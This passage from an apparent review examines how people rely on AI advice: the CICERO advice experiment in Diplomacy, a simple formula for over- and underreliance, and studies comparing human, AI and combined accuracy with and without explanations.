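Orner and colleagues did not have people play out their choices, but Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, tested advice during full games of Diplomacy. The advice came from CICERO, a program that plays the game very well and negotiates in ordinary language. CICERO suggested a set of moves or a message to send to another player, without giving reasons. The results are therefore a useful baseline for what advice can do without explanation.

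Forty-one people took part in 12 games of Diplomacy that also included CICERO. Some had never played before, and others were experienced. Every turn, the system randomly gave each person move advice, message advice, both or neither.

| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Experienced | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

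Players gained the most points in turns when they had both move and message advice. Move advice alone slightly increased their gains, and message advice alone slightly reduced them. Having no advice lowered the expected gain by only about 0.05 points per turn, and the paper reports no significance tests for these differences.

Gu and colleagues conclude that advice lets beginners compete with experienced players. In five games where beginners had both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated before the end, compared with the usual three or four. But the games stopped after three hours at most, so players had less time to be eliminated. The researchers also didn't test the beginners afterwards without advice.

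The acceptance rates are a poor measure of how much people relied on CICERO. Players could reject a set of moves and still use some of them, or rewrite a suggested message in their own words. The system also based its advice partly on the moves a player had already entered, so a match between the player's moves and the advice could mean that the advice had followed the player. At the start of a turn, beginners' moves overlapped with the advice by 80% on average, and by the end the overlap had fallen by about a tenth. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that beginners did not follow the advice blindly. The study doesn't show whether they were right to depart from it.

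### Following advice and deciding better

Two kinds of mistake are possible with advice. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. For a choice between two options, one of them correct, a person's accuracy with advice is

accuracy = qa + (1 − q)b

Here q is the share of advice that is right, a is how often the person follows right advice, and b is how often they reject wrong advice. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and people follow 70% of both its right and its wrong advice. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. If an explanation makes them follow 90% of both, their accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

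This is a large improvement, but they have not become any better at telling good advice from bad. They would also do better still by leaving the decision to the agent. To beat the agent, a person has to correct more of its mistakes than they introduce themselves:

(1 − q)b > q(1 − a)

None of the game studies measured this. In the Minecraft and Overcooked studies, people and agents did different jobs at the same time, so there was no single answer for the person to accept or reject. The Diplomacy experiment with heatmaps treated the model's preferred strategy as correct in every position. The random arrows in Overcooked come closest to a test with wrong information, and they made no clear difference to scores. But a player could see within a fraction of a second that an arrow was wrong, while a Diplomacy player may not find out for several turns that an alliance was bad.

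Studies outside games have measured both kinds of mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer and was right, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, so underreliance was the more common mistake. Accuracy was higher when a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement.

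Whether a person adds anything to the AI seems to depend on how good they are at the task alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

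People who were good at identifying birds could probably tell when the AI was wrong, while people who could barely recognise a fake review had little basis for overruling it. If this pattern holds in games, beginners should benefit from a strong agent's advice mainly by following it, and only good players are likely to improve on it.

Outside games, explanations have not reliably improved joint decisions. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone, but on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed these studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*. They found that teams with explanations did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner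 when people weren't told the correct answers. When people were told, the teams did an estimated 0.30 better, but the range of plausible values included zero, and no study had varied this feedback experimentally. Some explanations also seem to increase reliance on wrong advice, as the lists of ingredients did in the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Others add little to the advice. The dermatologists in *Beyond AI advice* were no more accurate when the AI explained its diagnosis than when it only gave one.
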